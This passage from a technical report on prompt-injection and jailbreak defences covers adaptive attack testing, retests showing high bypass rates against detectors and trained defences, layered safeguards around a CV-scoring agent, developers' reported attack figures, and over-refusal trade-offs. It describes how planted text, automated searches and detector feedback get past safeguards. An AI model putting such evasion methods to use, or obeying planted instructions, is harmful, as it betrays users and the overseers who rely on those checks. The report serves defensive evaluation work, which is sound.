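| Probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Most of the saving comes from running the Haiku classifier on fewer exchanges. Let the compute needed to run it on all traffic be 1. The smaller model needs about a third as much to screen all traffic and sends 10% of exchanges on to the Haiku classifier, for a total of about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe needs almost no compute and sends on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055. This is roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the table.

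The evidence that the final system is also the hardest to break is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed.

Four of the 13 attacks on the first system got answers to all eight questions at half detail. That system had the same basic design as the 2025 prototype, which no universal jailbreak had beaten, but it refused only 0.073% of traffic, compared with the prototype's 44%. The prototype's success was therefore weak evidence that a usable version would be secure. The final system held out against universal jailbreaks for an estimated 1,736 hours, with a refusal rate low enough for a product. But experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with the smaller model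 in front, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Why a short list of subjects is easier to guard

An attacker who wants instructions for making a weapon needs them to appear in the answer in some form, whatever trick produced them, so an output check has something fairly constant to look for. Disguising the answer can help the attacker get past this check, but it can also make the answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other.

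Injections can be about any subject, so a detector that looks for forbidden content can miss them. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard, a detector of this kind, caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections.

A short list helps less when ordinary users often ask about the subjects on it. Few people need to know how to purify a nerve agent, but programmers regularly ask about security flaws, and the preferred Gemini probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions. Sharma and colleagues also found that their second version's refusals were more noticeable on harmless chemistry questions than on other traffic, so the refusal rate on a service for chemistry students is likely to be above 0.05%.

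These classifiers also protect only against the subjects on their list. Anthropic's weapons classifiers would not block the cruel poem or remove the hidden line from the CV. A developer could add cruel poems to the list, but could not list "instructions the recruiter did not give" as a subject, because such instructions can be about anything. To recognise them, a detector has to compare the text with the recruiter's request, as DataFilter does, and an attacker can then make the planted line look like part of that request.

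## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt

DataFilter stopped the strongest fixed attack on AgentDojo every time, but in an adaptive test, an automated search that could revise its attacks to get past the defence succeeded in 83% of cases. A static test would have missed this weakness because its attacks don't change in response to the defence.

### A test procedure

Suppose the recruiter from earlier sections wants to know whether a candidate could win an interview by hiding text in a CV. A test could go like this:

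1. State what the attacker controls, sees and wants. The candidate controls one CV, never sees the score, and wants it to be above the cut-off for an interview.
2. Tell the testers how the defence works, including its rules, detectors and training. Hold back only secrets such as passwords.
3. Set a budget of attempts, computing power and working hours, and spend the same budget on the assistant without the defence.
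4. Run an automated search that revises its attacks after each response. Start it several times, since results vary between runs.
5. Have skilled people attack the same system.
6. Read every apparent success and check that the attacker really got what they wanted.
7. Report the share of cases broken after one attempt, ten, 100 and so on, with and without the defence, together with benign utility.

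A test can fairly limit where the attacker can write. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) objects to tests in which the attacker can change anything in the agent's surroundings. A job candidate attacking a recruiter's agent, for example, can't edit the recruiter's calendar. Assuming that the attacker doesn't know the defence is riskier, because details leak and a candidate might buy the same software to practise on. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) therefore assumes an attacker who knows every technical detail except secret credentials.

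Attackers can succeed more often when they know how a defence works. The defence MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the same tool call appears in both runs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked MELON on Llama-3.3-70B with an automated search. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with it.

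The manual check matters because a search program maximises whatever score it gets. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, one of their programs raised its score in a way that revealed nothing about the defence. They read all the successful attacks to exclude such cases.

Tests that compare attacks also need carefully chosen limits on how many responses and separate searches each attack is allowed, because these limits can change which attack does better. Nguyen and colleagues found that a method that rewrites requests beat one based on fictional scenarios by 32 percentage points on Vicuna-7B. After they changed the limits, the rewriting method trailed by 50 points.

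### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, published their retest of 12 defences in October 2025. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work: a search guided by a language model, an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning, a search using the target model's gradients, or human red-teaming. The table covers ten of the defences. The detector and MELON rows are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

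| Family | Defence | Fixed or weaker attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt templates | Spotlighting; repeating the task | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Adversarial training | StruQ | 2% or less | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 15–28% | 90–94% |
| Detectors | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Hidden tests | DataSentinel | 0–7% | over 80% |
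| Hidden tests | MELON | 0% | 89% |

The other two defences target jailbreaks. The attacker model succeeded 98% of the time against RPO (the optimised safety text) and 100% of the time against circuit breakers.

Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. The 1% for prompt templates is the lowest result on any model with a noticeable attack rate, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro the fixed attack already got past Spotlighting 28% of the time. The retest used the delimiter version of Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues had themselves advised against, so the result is weaker evidence about datamarking. The StruQ paper had already reported that GCG succeeded more than half the time. DataSentinel's 80% measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task, which is not quite an attack success rate.

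Comparing the same model with and without a defence is a fairer test of it. The next table makes this comparison for the search attack, which could use up to 800 queries on each of 80 AgentDojo cases. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defence.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: benign utility | GPT-5 Mini: search attack | GPT-5 Mini: benign utility |
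|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74.2% | 75% | 72.2% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 75.3% | 47% | 76.3% |
| Repeating the task | 95% | 73.2% | 69% | 75.3% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 39.2% | 81% | 42.3% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 39.2% | 49% | 53.6% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 72.2% | 75% | 77.3% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 58.8% | 56% | 60.8% |
| MELON | 89% | 57.7% | 71% | 66.0% |

PIGuard had the largest gain on Gemini, 29 points, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Spotlighting gained 28 points on GPT-5 Mini without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed. That result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that prompt templates add no robustness. However, they also report that the search varies a lot from run to run, so the gain might shrink if someone repeated the test. Even a 47% attack success rate is far too high for an agent that sends email.

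### People against automated search

The human study was a competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 participants attacked AgentDojo agents through a web page that showed the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They beat all 40 challenges, even though they weren't told which model they faced or whether it had a defence, and so knew less than the procedure above recommends.

Twenty-nine combinations of task, model and defence appeared in both the competition and the automated test. At least one person succeeded in each case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. However, hundreds of people took part, each starting from scratch, and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A company that can afford only one tester should probably run the search as well.

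The competition also shows why the share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. The competition gave prizes for the shortest successful attack, so participants had a reason to keep submitting variations of one that already worked, and the higher rate probably doesn't mean Spotlighting made the model easier to attack.

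Public contests can produce far more attempted attacks than a company's own staff could make. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped analyse a contest in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models.

### Why the standard is so demanding

Nasr and colleagues base their standard on computer security, where designers assume that the attacker knows the system and has ample computing power. They also point to image classifiers. For about a decade, researchers published defences against altered images and reported good results from their own tests, but others regularly broke the defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language-model defences are in some ways worse, because many reuse old attack texts or run a standard search without adjusting it to the defence.

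In their view, testing can never prove that a defence works, only that a serious attempt to break it failed. Surviving their own attacks would not be enough either, and they warn developers against treating those attacks as a target.

*AgentSecBench* (2026) tests every defence against the same fixed attack and leaves out attackers who adapt over several turns, on the grounds that a comparison means little if one defence faces a stronger attack than another. That is a good reason to include a fixed attack, but it doesn't justify leaving out adaptive attackers, because testers can hold the search program and its budget constant and let the attack texts differ.

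### Objections to the retest

One objection is that 800 queries is more than a real attacker would make. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that attackers have limited resources and that a weakness matters only if exploiting it is worth the resources required. A model that can be jailbroken on the first attempt is easier to exploit than one that takes ten, yet the attack success rate is 100% for both when ten attempts are allowed. They propose plotting the success rate against the attacker's total computation, including any helper models. This also shows that the computation needed to jailbreak a single model varied between categories of harm by a factor of up to about five.

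Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work at all, not how much effort it takes to break them. Their data provide a better answer, because most successful searches needed only a fraction of the query budget. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries to the first success, among searches that succeeded, was 13 without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one. On GPT-5 Mini it was between 38 and 110. But the recruiter's candidate may be able to submit only one CV and see no score, so for that system it matters more whether an attack developed on a similar assistant also works there than how many attempts the attack takes.

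Another fair objection is that the search received each detector's verdict and confidence score, which a real service would normally hide. The 90–94% rates could be lower without this feedback. But the people in the competition had no such scores and still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors. A developer can measure the effect on a particular system by running the search with and without the feedback. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for a different kind of feedback in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. The attacker's success rate rose from 27% to 39% when it could read the reasoning of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

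The retest mostly evaluated defences one at a time, although companies often use several together. The results for the few combinations it included are discouraging. With PIGuard as the detector, the search succeeded 61% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B and 64% on Meta-SecAlign, which is the same model after adversarial training. With Model Armor as the detector, it succeeded 82% of the time on both. Adversarial training therefore added no visible protection to either detector, though two pairs are too few to judge other combinations.

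The rows of the first table also come from different benchmarks with different rules for success, and Nasr and colleagues say the numbers should not be used to rank the defences. For example, the 96% for Meta-SecAlign and the 100% for StruQ do not show that Meta-SecAlign is safer, because the attacker had to make an agent take an action in the Meta-SecAlign test but only had to make a model produce a phrase in the StruQ test.

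More importantly, the retest left out systems such as CaMeL and IPIGuard, which fix the agent's plan before it reads outside text. The researchers reasoned that attacks on these systems were bound to fail in most of the cases they had chosen. The retest is therefore no evidence against restricting what an agent may do.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports a small test of one such restriction, Progent, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Progent cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to mislead the model that sets Progent's permissions succeeded 2.6% of the time, perhaps because the disguise also made it less persuasive to the agent. An attacker who knew both attacks would choose the fixed one, so 4.2% is the better guide to the risk. The agent also completed fewer of its tasks under the fixed attack,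 27.1% instead of 45.2%. Progent held up against an attacker who knew its design, but a single hand-written attack is a weak test.

### What 100 attempts can do

Reporting success against effort matters because small chances add up over repeated attempts. An attacker with an independent 1% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 90% after 230.

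Real attempts are seldom independent, because attackers learn from earlier ones. In one experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, attacking agents that started without any stored strategies broke 65 of 100 test cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts per case. When the agents could save what had worked and use it on later cases, they broke 95.

Differences between requests, however, reduce the number on which an attacker eventually succeeds. Suppose that attempts succeed 10% of the time on 10 of 100 requests and never on the other 90. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each request the attacker has succeeded on about ten of them, rather than the 63 expected if every request had a 1% chance per attempt.

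In real tests too, attack success rises more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if attempts were independent and every case were equally vulnerable. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which put attack success at 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. Under those two assumptions, 4.7% would have grown to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repeating attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80% in tests by the institute that became CAISI. Under the same assumptions, two attempts would have given 82%. Because repeating attacks raises their success rate, CAISI recommends testing them more than once.

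Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give a formula for predicting the effect of many attempts from a few. They let each request have its own chance of success and assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If *S*(*n*) is the share of requests broken after *n* attempts, then for a larger number *N*

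1 − *S*(*N*) ≈ [1 − *S*(*n*)] × (*n*/*N*)ᶜ.

The exponent *c* is small when many requests are nearly immune. In tests, 100 attempts per request were enough to predict the success rate after 1,000 with an average error below two percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. A rough fit to the last two Claude figures gives *c* ≈ 0.25 and a success rate of about 79% after 1,000 attempts. The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts, so it could underestimate the success rate of an attacker who adapts. It also needs a new fit for each set of requests.

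Repetition also gives a judge more chances to mislabel a safe answer as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak. The success rate was 100% when measured by searching for refusal phrases. With a language model as judge, it was 50%, up from zero in the single-attempt test. Some answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. The rise is a reason not to rely on one refusal, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

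### Later defences and stronger attackers

Adaptive tests have become more common since the retest, although they differ in what the attacker knows. *AttriGuard* (2026), which tries to identify what caused each tool call, was tested against a search that used 200 full runs per case, had a description of the defence, and could learn which calls the defence had blocked. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained a separate attacker for each defended model. PIPETTE's low rates of 0–10% came from searches that revised their attacks but had no instructions specific to the defence, so they tested only part of what an adaptive attacker can do. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers faced a much harder test from red-teamers, who spent thousands of hours on them.

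Independent tests are useful because a defence's developers have little incentive to break it. *PIArena* (2026), a shared testing platform, runs eight published defences, including DataFilter and PIGuard, against both simple attacks and a dynamic one that draws on different strategies. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of protecting secrets against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every method that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each response before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. This success doesn't carry over to attacks that aim for a cruel poem or an inflated CV score, because those outputs have no fixed form.

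The value of an adaptive test depends on how strong the attacker is. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used teams of 16 agents that shared notes and could make 320 attempts in total at each of 100 cases. The agents tried to make the model carry out a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, so it couldn't resist just by recognising harm. The table gives attack success rates for four of the models they tested. The Gemini models had no outside defences.

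| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |

The weaker attacker had no successes against Gemini 4 Argon in 100 cases. The usual 95% upper limit on the success rate for that result is about 3%, but it applies only to that attacker and budget. A stronger attacker succeeded in 13 cases with the same number of attempts and in 34 with about twice as many. The cases are synthetic and the planted actions harmless, so 34% is not an estimate of how often real attacks would do damage.

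Outsiders will find such results hard to check because most developers of adaptive attacks keep their code private to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one reproducible open-source tool. With Gemini 3.6 Flash's outside defences switched on, the tool broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo cases, while a version of their own attacker broke 6 with at most 25 queries per case. A low success rate from a public tool is therefore weak evidence of security. A company that builds its own attacker should keep it and rerun the test with a stronger model whenever one becomes available, even if the defence hasn't changed.

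## Combining defences in a deployed system

When a developer runs several defences in sequence, an attack has to get past all of them to succeed. How much this helps depends on how many of the attacks missed by the earlier defences are caught by the later ones. Each defence can also add false alarms, delay and computation.

### One CV and five layers

Suppose the recruiter's assistant can now send email as well as score CVs. The recruiter asks it to score a new CV and invite the candidate if the score is above the cut-off. The candidate has planted text in the CV to make the assistant raise the score and send other applicants' details to an outside address.

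| Layer | What it does | What it can still catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Code deletes invisible text, and a detector reads the rest | Hidden lines and familiar injections | A visible line that looks like part of the CV |
| Hardened model | Treats the CV as outside material and ignores instructions in it | Instructions that the detector missed | False claims, and attacks unlike those in its training |
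| Action limits | Allow one email, to the address on the application form | The leak to an outsider, however the CV words it | An invitation the candidate has not earned |
| Output checks | Search the email for other applicants' data and compare the score with the CV | Leaked data, or a score with no support in the CV | A score with false but plausible reasons |
| Logging | Records the CV, each layer's verdict and each tool call | A pattern across many CVs | The first successful attack |

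Few attacks have to get past all five layers. The limit on email stops the leak even if the first two layers fail, but it does nothing about the score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a commercial system of this kind. The model has learned to refuse forbidden requests. For higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor its activations as it writes. If they detect a likely problem, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. A fast classifier also picks out conversations about biology or computer security and passes them to a slower model that can block a response. Accounts that repeatedly raise concern may get stricter treatment, which can catch a user who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests.

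Another monitor reads an agent's reasoning and actions while it works and can pause or end the conversation. Because it runs alongside the agent, it doesn't delay each step, but OpenAI warns that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. An action that can't be undone, such as a payment, needs a check that finishes before the action is taken.

### Layers that miss the same attacks

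Suppose each of two layers misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1), or 10 of every 1,000 attacks. If their errors are correlated, so that the second layer misses 60% of the attacks that get past the first, together they miss 6% (0.1 × 0.6), or 60 of every 1,000. A third layer that misses 80% of those 60 would still let 48 through.

In general, if the layers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of attacks and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

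*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)].

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss the same attack with probability 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. A joint miss rate of 6% therefore means a correlation of about 0.56.

Two layers are likely to make the same errors if they were trained on the same attacks or react to the same stock phrases. To reduce this overlap, OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from the classifiers that screen for them. The model's system card does not report how much overlap remains. A developer can measure it by collecting attacks that got past the first layer and counting how many the second also misses, which testing each layer alone would not show.

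Published results with and without safeguards give a rough idea of what the extra layers contribute. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, a reduction of about 98%. In an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, also reported by VentureBeat, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so most of the risk remained. Part of the contrast probably comes from the much larger number of attempts, though the models and tasks also differed.

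An attacker who learns what gets past both layers can send more of it, so a joint miss rate of 6% on a fixed list is not an upper limit. In the retest by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search beat the detector PIGuard about as often with an adversarially trained model as with the original.

A layer can also lose much of its value when the developer improves another layer. OpenAI tested agents on workplace tasks that had ambiguous instructions, with and without a policy telling the agent when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. These tasks weren't prompt attacks, but a defence against attacks could lose value in the same way if a better model already resists the ones it was good at catching.

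### False alarms, delay and cost

If each of two detectors wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs and their errors are independent, a system that blocks whatever either one flags will block 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of harmless inputs. With five such detectors, the figure is 4.9%. In the two-detector system, the developer can instead block only inputs that both flag, which nearly eliminates false alarms but lets more attacks through.

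| Rule for blocking | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two flags the input | 1% | 1.99% |
| Both flag the input | 19% | 0.01% |

When a detector that needs little compute chooses which inputs a more accurate one examines, the system catches an attack only if both detectors flag it, because the second never sees an attack that the first misses. The first detector therefore needs a low threshold so that it misses few attacks, and the second can clear the false alarms.

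OpenAI reports that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on and found that the system refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But false alarms also increased, from about 1% of harmless requests to 4.7%. The model and its safeguards both changed, so the test can't show which caused the increase in false alarms.

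The delay from combining detectors depends on whether they run one after another and how many inputs each one checks. Suppose an agent reads 20 tool results, and Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b check each one in turn. At the speeds Waibl and colleagues measured, 0.19 and 0.72 seconds per prompt, they add 18.2 seconds. Running both models at the same time on each result reduces this to 14.4 seconds. If the faster model checks all 20 and passes only one on to the slower model, the delay is about 4.5 seconds.

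Each check adds to the total compute used, even when the checks run in parallel. Suppose the main model uses 1 unit of compute per request, an input detector 0.02 and an output classifier 0.25. A reviewing model that uses as much compute as the main one but runs on only 5% of requests adds 0.05 on average. The total is 1.32 units, or 32% more than the unprotected model uses. OpenAI has not published the equivalent figure for GPT-6 Astra, but its system card describes the compute used by the monitor for agents as significant.

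Staff time may cost more than computing. If the system flags 2% of 10,000 harmless requests a day and each flagged request takes two minutes to review, staff spend 6 hours and 40 minutes a day on false alarms.

### What developers reported in late 2026

OpenAI tested GPT-6 against jailbreaks without the classifiers it uses in production. Attacker models, including its automated red-teamer GPT-Red, wrote a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and computer security. Depending on the category, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5–98.3% of them, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8–90.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8–59.0%. The gap between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 overstates the progress, because the attackers designed the prompts to break earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the high scores. In a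 second test, attackers adapted over several turns, and a model passed only if it resisted every attempt. The GPT-6 models again did better than their predecessors.

The table's injection results, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are converted to attack success rates. The figures for Claude Opus 5, which is older than Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Gemini result comes from the test by Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

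| Model | Test | Attempts | Outside safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injections from GPT-Red | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injections from GPT-Red | Average per query | Not stated | 2.87% (second-hand) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan | Any of 15 | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan injection benchmark | Any of 15 | Unclear | 2.0% |
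| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Unclear | Unclear | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 cases, attacked by teams of agents | Any of 320 | Off | 34% |

The GPT-6 Sol figure corresponds to a reported resistance of 97.13%. OpenAI's card plots this result but does not state the number, which appears in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Cross credits the blog CellCog's reading of the card and also gives 95.80% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna, a failure rate of 4.20%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a failure rate of 2.94% for the older GPT-5.6 Luna. That would make GPT-6 Luna worse than its predecessor, although OpenAI describes the newer model's resistance as substantially better. Either the test changed or somebody misread the plot, so 97.13% is best treated as approximate.

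GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections. OpenAI also tested dots, its always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, by sending them 50,000 simulated emails in 100 separate runs. The emails included 16,600 attacks, none of which succeeded. If every attack were an independent test, the success rate would be below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. But the 166 attacks in each run all reached the same agent. If only the runs are independent, the upper limit is about 3% of runs having a successful attack. Human red-teamers found weaknesses in dots, most of which needed a lot of preparation along with very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

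ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the attack success rate against Opus 5 falls to "~0" when the model's own training is combined with probes that look for injections and Auto Mode in the coding tool Claude Code. This is weak evidence about how well the model resists attacks when a company uses it without the probes and Auto Mode. According to Anthropic's system cards, Opus 5 also handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt.

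*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's latest models are the same model with different safeguards. A jailbreak test of the bare model therefore applies to both, while a test with safeguards on applies only to the version tested. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the safeguards differ mainly in biology and cybersecurity, so the two may well resist ordinary injections about equally.

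### Why the figures do not make a ranking

If the table were sorted by its last column, Opus 5 would rank both first and third, and GPT-6 Astra both second and fifth. Most of the differences between rows could come from how the tests differ.

The two Astra results differ by a factor of 40. Part of the reason is the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeded 0.21% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 3.1%. The rest must come from other differences, such as the attacks used. OpenAI used GPT-Red's approach in training Astra, so a test built from GPT-Red's attacks is likely to make Astra look more robust than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 18 times Astra's on that test, but only about three times Astra's on Gray Swan's (27.0% against 8.5%).

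The security company Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions, including one described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). This makes its results the best candidates for comparing companies, and the gap between 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra may reflect a real difference. A reader can't be sure without knowing that both companies used the same attacks and tools, and equivalent safeguards. The developers also have some familiarity with the test, since employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the competition paper and OpenAI used a replica of the competition to evaluate GPT-Red.

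Even one company's figures for the same model can differ between tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives a browser attack success rate of 0.68% (one success in 148) for Claude Mythos Preview without safeguards. A month later, the Opus 4.8 card reported 5.9% per attempt for the same model, according to VentureBeat. Someone who compared the first figure with another model's result from the later test could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

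None of these rates predicts how often attacks will succeed in real use, as TechRepublic points out for GPT-5.6. How often they succeed also depends on how many people attack a product, which tools it has and what those tools can access. A company choosing between models should test each one inside its own product, with the same attacker, the same number of attempts and the safeguards it intends to use.

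### Finding an attack and repairing the system

If a new attack succeeds 50 times a day, and the company takes five days to notice it and two more to patch the system, the attack succeeds 350 times. Better logs that help the company notice the attack a day sooner would prevent 50 of those successes, as many as patching the system a day faster.

A repair could go like this:

1. Find the attack through logs, user reports or red-teaming, and save everything needed to reproduce it.
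2. Work out its strategy and produce variants, so that the patch covers more than one wording.
3. Contain it immediately, for example by switching off a tool, then update the detector or retrain the model.
4. Test the patched system on the new attack and its variants, on older attacks, and on ordinary tasks.
5. Release the patch to a small share of traffic, watch the false alarms, and add the attack to the permanent test set.

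Containment is especially urgent when an attack can spread. Cross reports that OpenAI's red team, testing in simulated environments, found injections that made an agent copy the injected text into its emails, files and Slack posts, where other agents could read it. Retraining a model would be far too slow as a first response to such an attack.

The fault may also lie in ordinary software. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, a framework that connects models to tools. The flaws let prompt injections run unauthorised code. As Cross notes, the weakness was in the framework and not the model, so it should be fixed in the framework.

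OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections generated by GPT-Red, an attacker it keeps separate from the models it releases. On a benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, a model from four months earlier, according to The Hacker News (2026). Feeding attacks back into training is useful for a developer that releases models every few months, but a company that rents the model has to rely on rules and detectors between releases.

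For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran known jailbreaks against the model and its safeguards and found no material loss of protection. Searches for new methods still found jailbreaks that produced help with developing software exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Passing the old tests was therefore weak evidence of protection against new attacks. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 processor-hours (about 23 years on a single processor), counting only those used to run the model under attack. Four outside companies also tested the safeguards, with feedback on which stage had blocked each attempt, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

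A smaller company can't repeat that search, but it can keep a test set of old attacks and rerun it after every patch. The set remains useful even when every new model passes it. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests from its system cards because recent models score near the maximum, so the tests are poor measures of progress. A sudden failure on such a test would still show that a patch had broken something.

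New training can weaken existing protection. Qwen3-4B, for example, became more vulnerable to GCG after extra training against readable jailbreaks. New training can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. On OpenAI's biology tests, the average safety score for the most dangerous requests rose from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.998 for GPT-6 Sol, while the score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.989 to 0.964. If these scores are shares of requests, wrongful refusals more than tripled, from 1.1% to 3.6%.

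Small repairs need the same tests. When red-teamers found that dots sometimes handled sensitive information badly, OpenAI changed when the agent must ask the user for confirmation and retested selected scenarios. The change fixed the problem in those scenarios. But stricter rules can mean more questions for users, so a company making a similar change should count the questions on ordinary tasks before and after.

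Developers who replace the main model should run the full set of tests, even if no new attack has appeared. They should also retrain any detector that reads the model's internal states, as OpenAI does for each of its models.

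## Whether any filter or training set can cover every attack

Repairing a system after each new attack leaves open whether a large enough training set or a good enough filter could cover every attack in advance. Researchers have proved several results on this question, each for a simplified system, so the relevance of a result to a real defence depends on whether that defence meets the result's assumptions.

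### How many examples robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared ordinary and robust learning in a very simple setting. Each input *x* is a list of *d* numbers and belongs to one of two classes, *y* = +1 or *y* = −1:

*x* = *yθ* + noise.

The list *θ* holds the typical values for the first class, each about 1 in size, and is not given to the learner. The noise on each number grows in proportion to *d*¹ᐟ⁴. Even so, one labelled example is usually enough to classify 99% of new inputs correctly, because the errors on thousands of numbers largely cancel out.

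Now suppose an attacker can change every number by up to *ε*. Each change is small, but the attacker can push all the numbers against the learner's estimate at once, so the changes add up. The number of examples needed to get 99% right under attack then lies between about

*cε*²√*d* ÷ log *d* and *c*′*ε*²√*d*,

where *c* and *c*′ are constants. Below the lower bound, no learning method does noticeably better than guessing. If *ε* stays the same and *d* grows from 10,000 to a million, robust learning needs roughly ten times as many examples, while ordinary learning still needs one.

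A better training algorithm cannot overcome the lower bound, but prior knowledge about the data might. The proof assumes that *θ* could take almost any value, but Schmidt and colleagues point out that a method may need to work only for the values found in real data. Pretraining gives a language model a great deal of prior knowledge about text.

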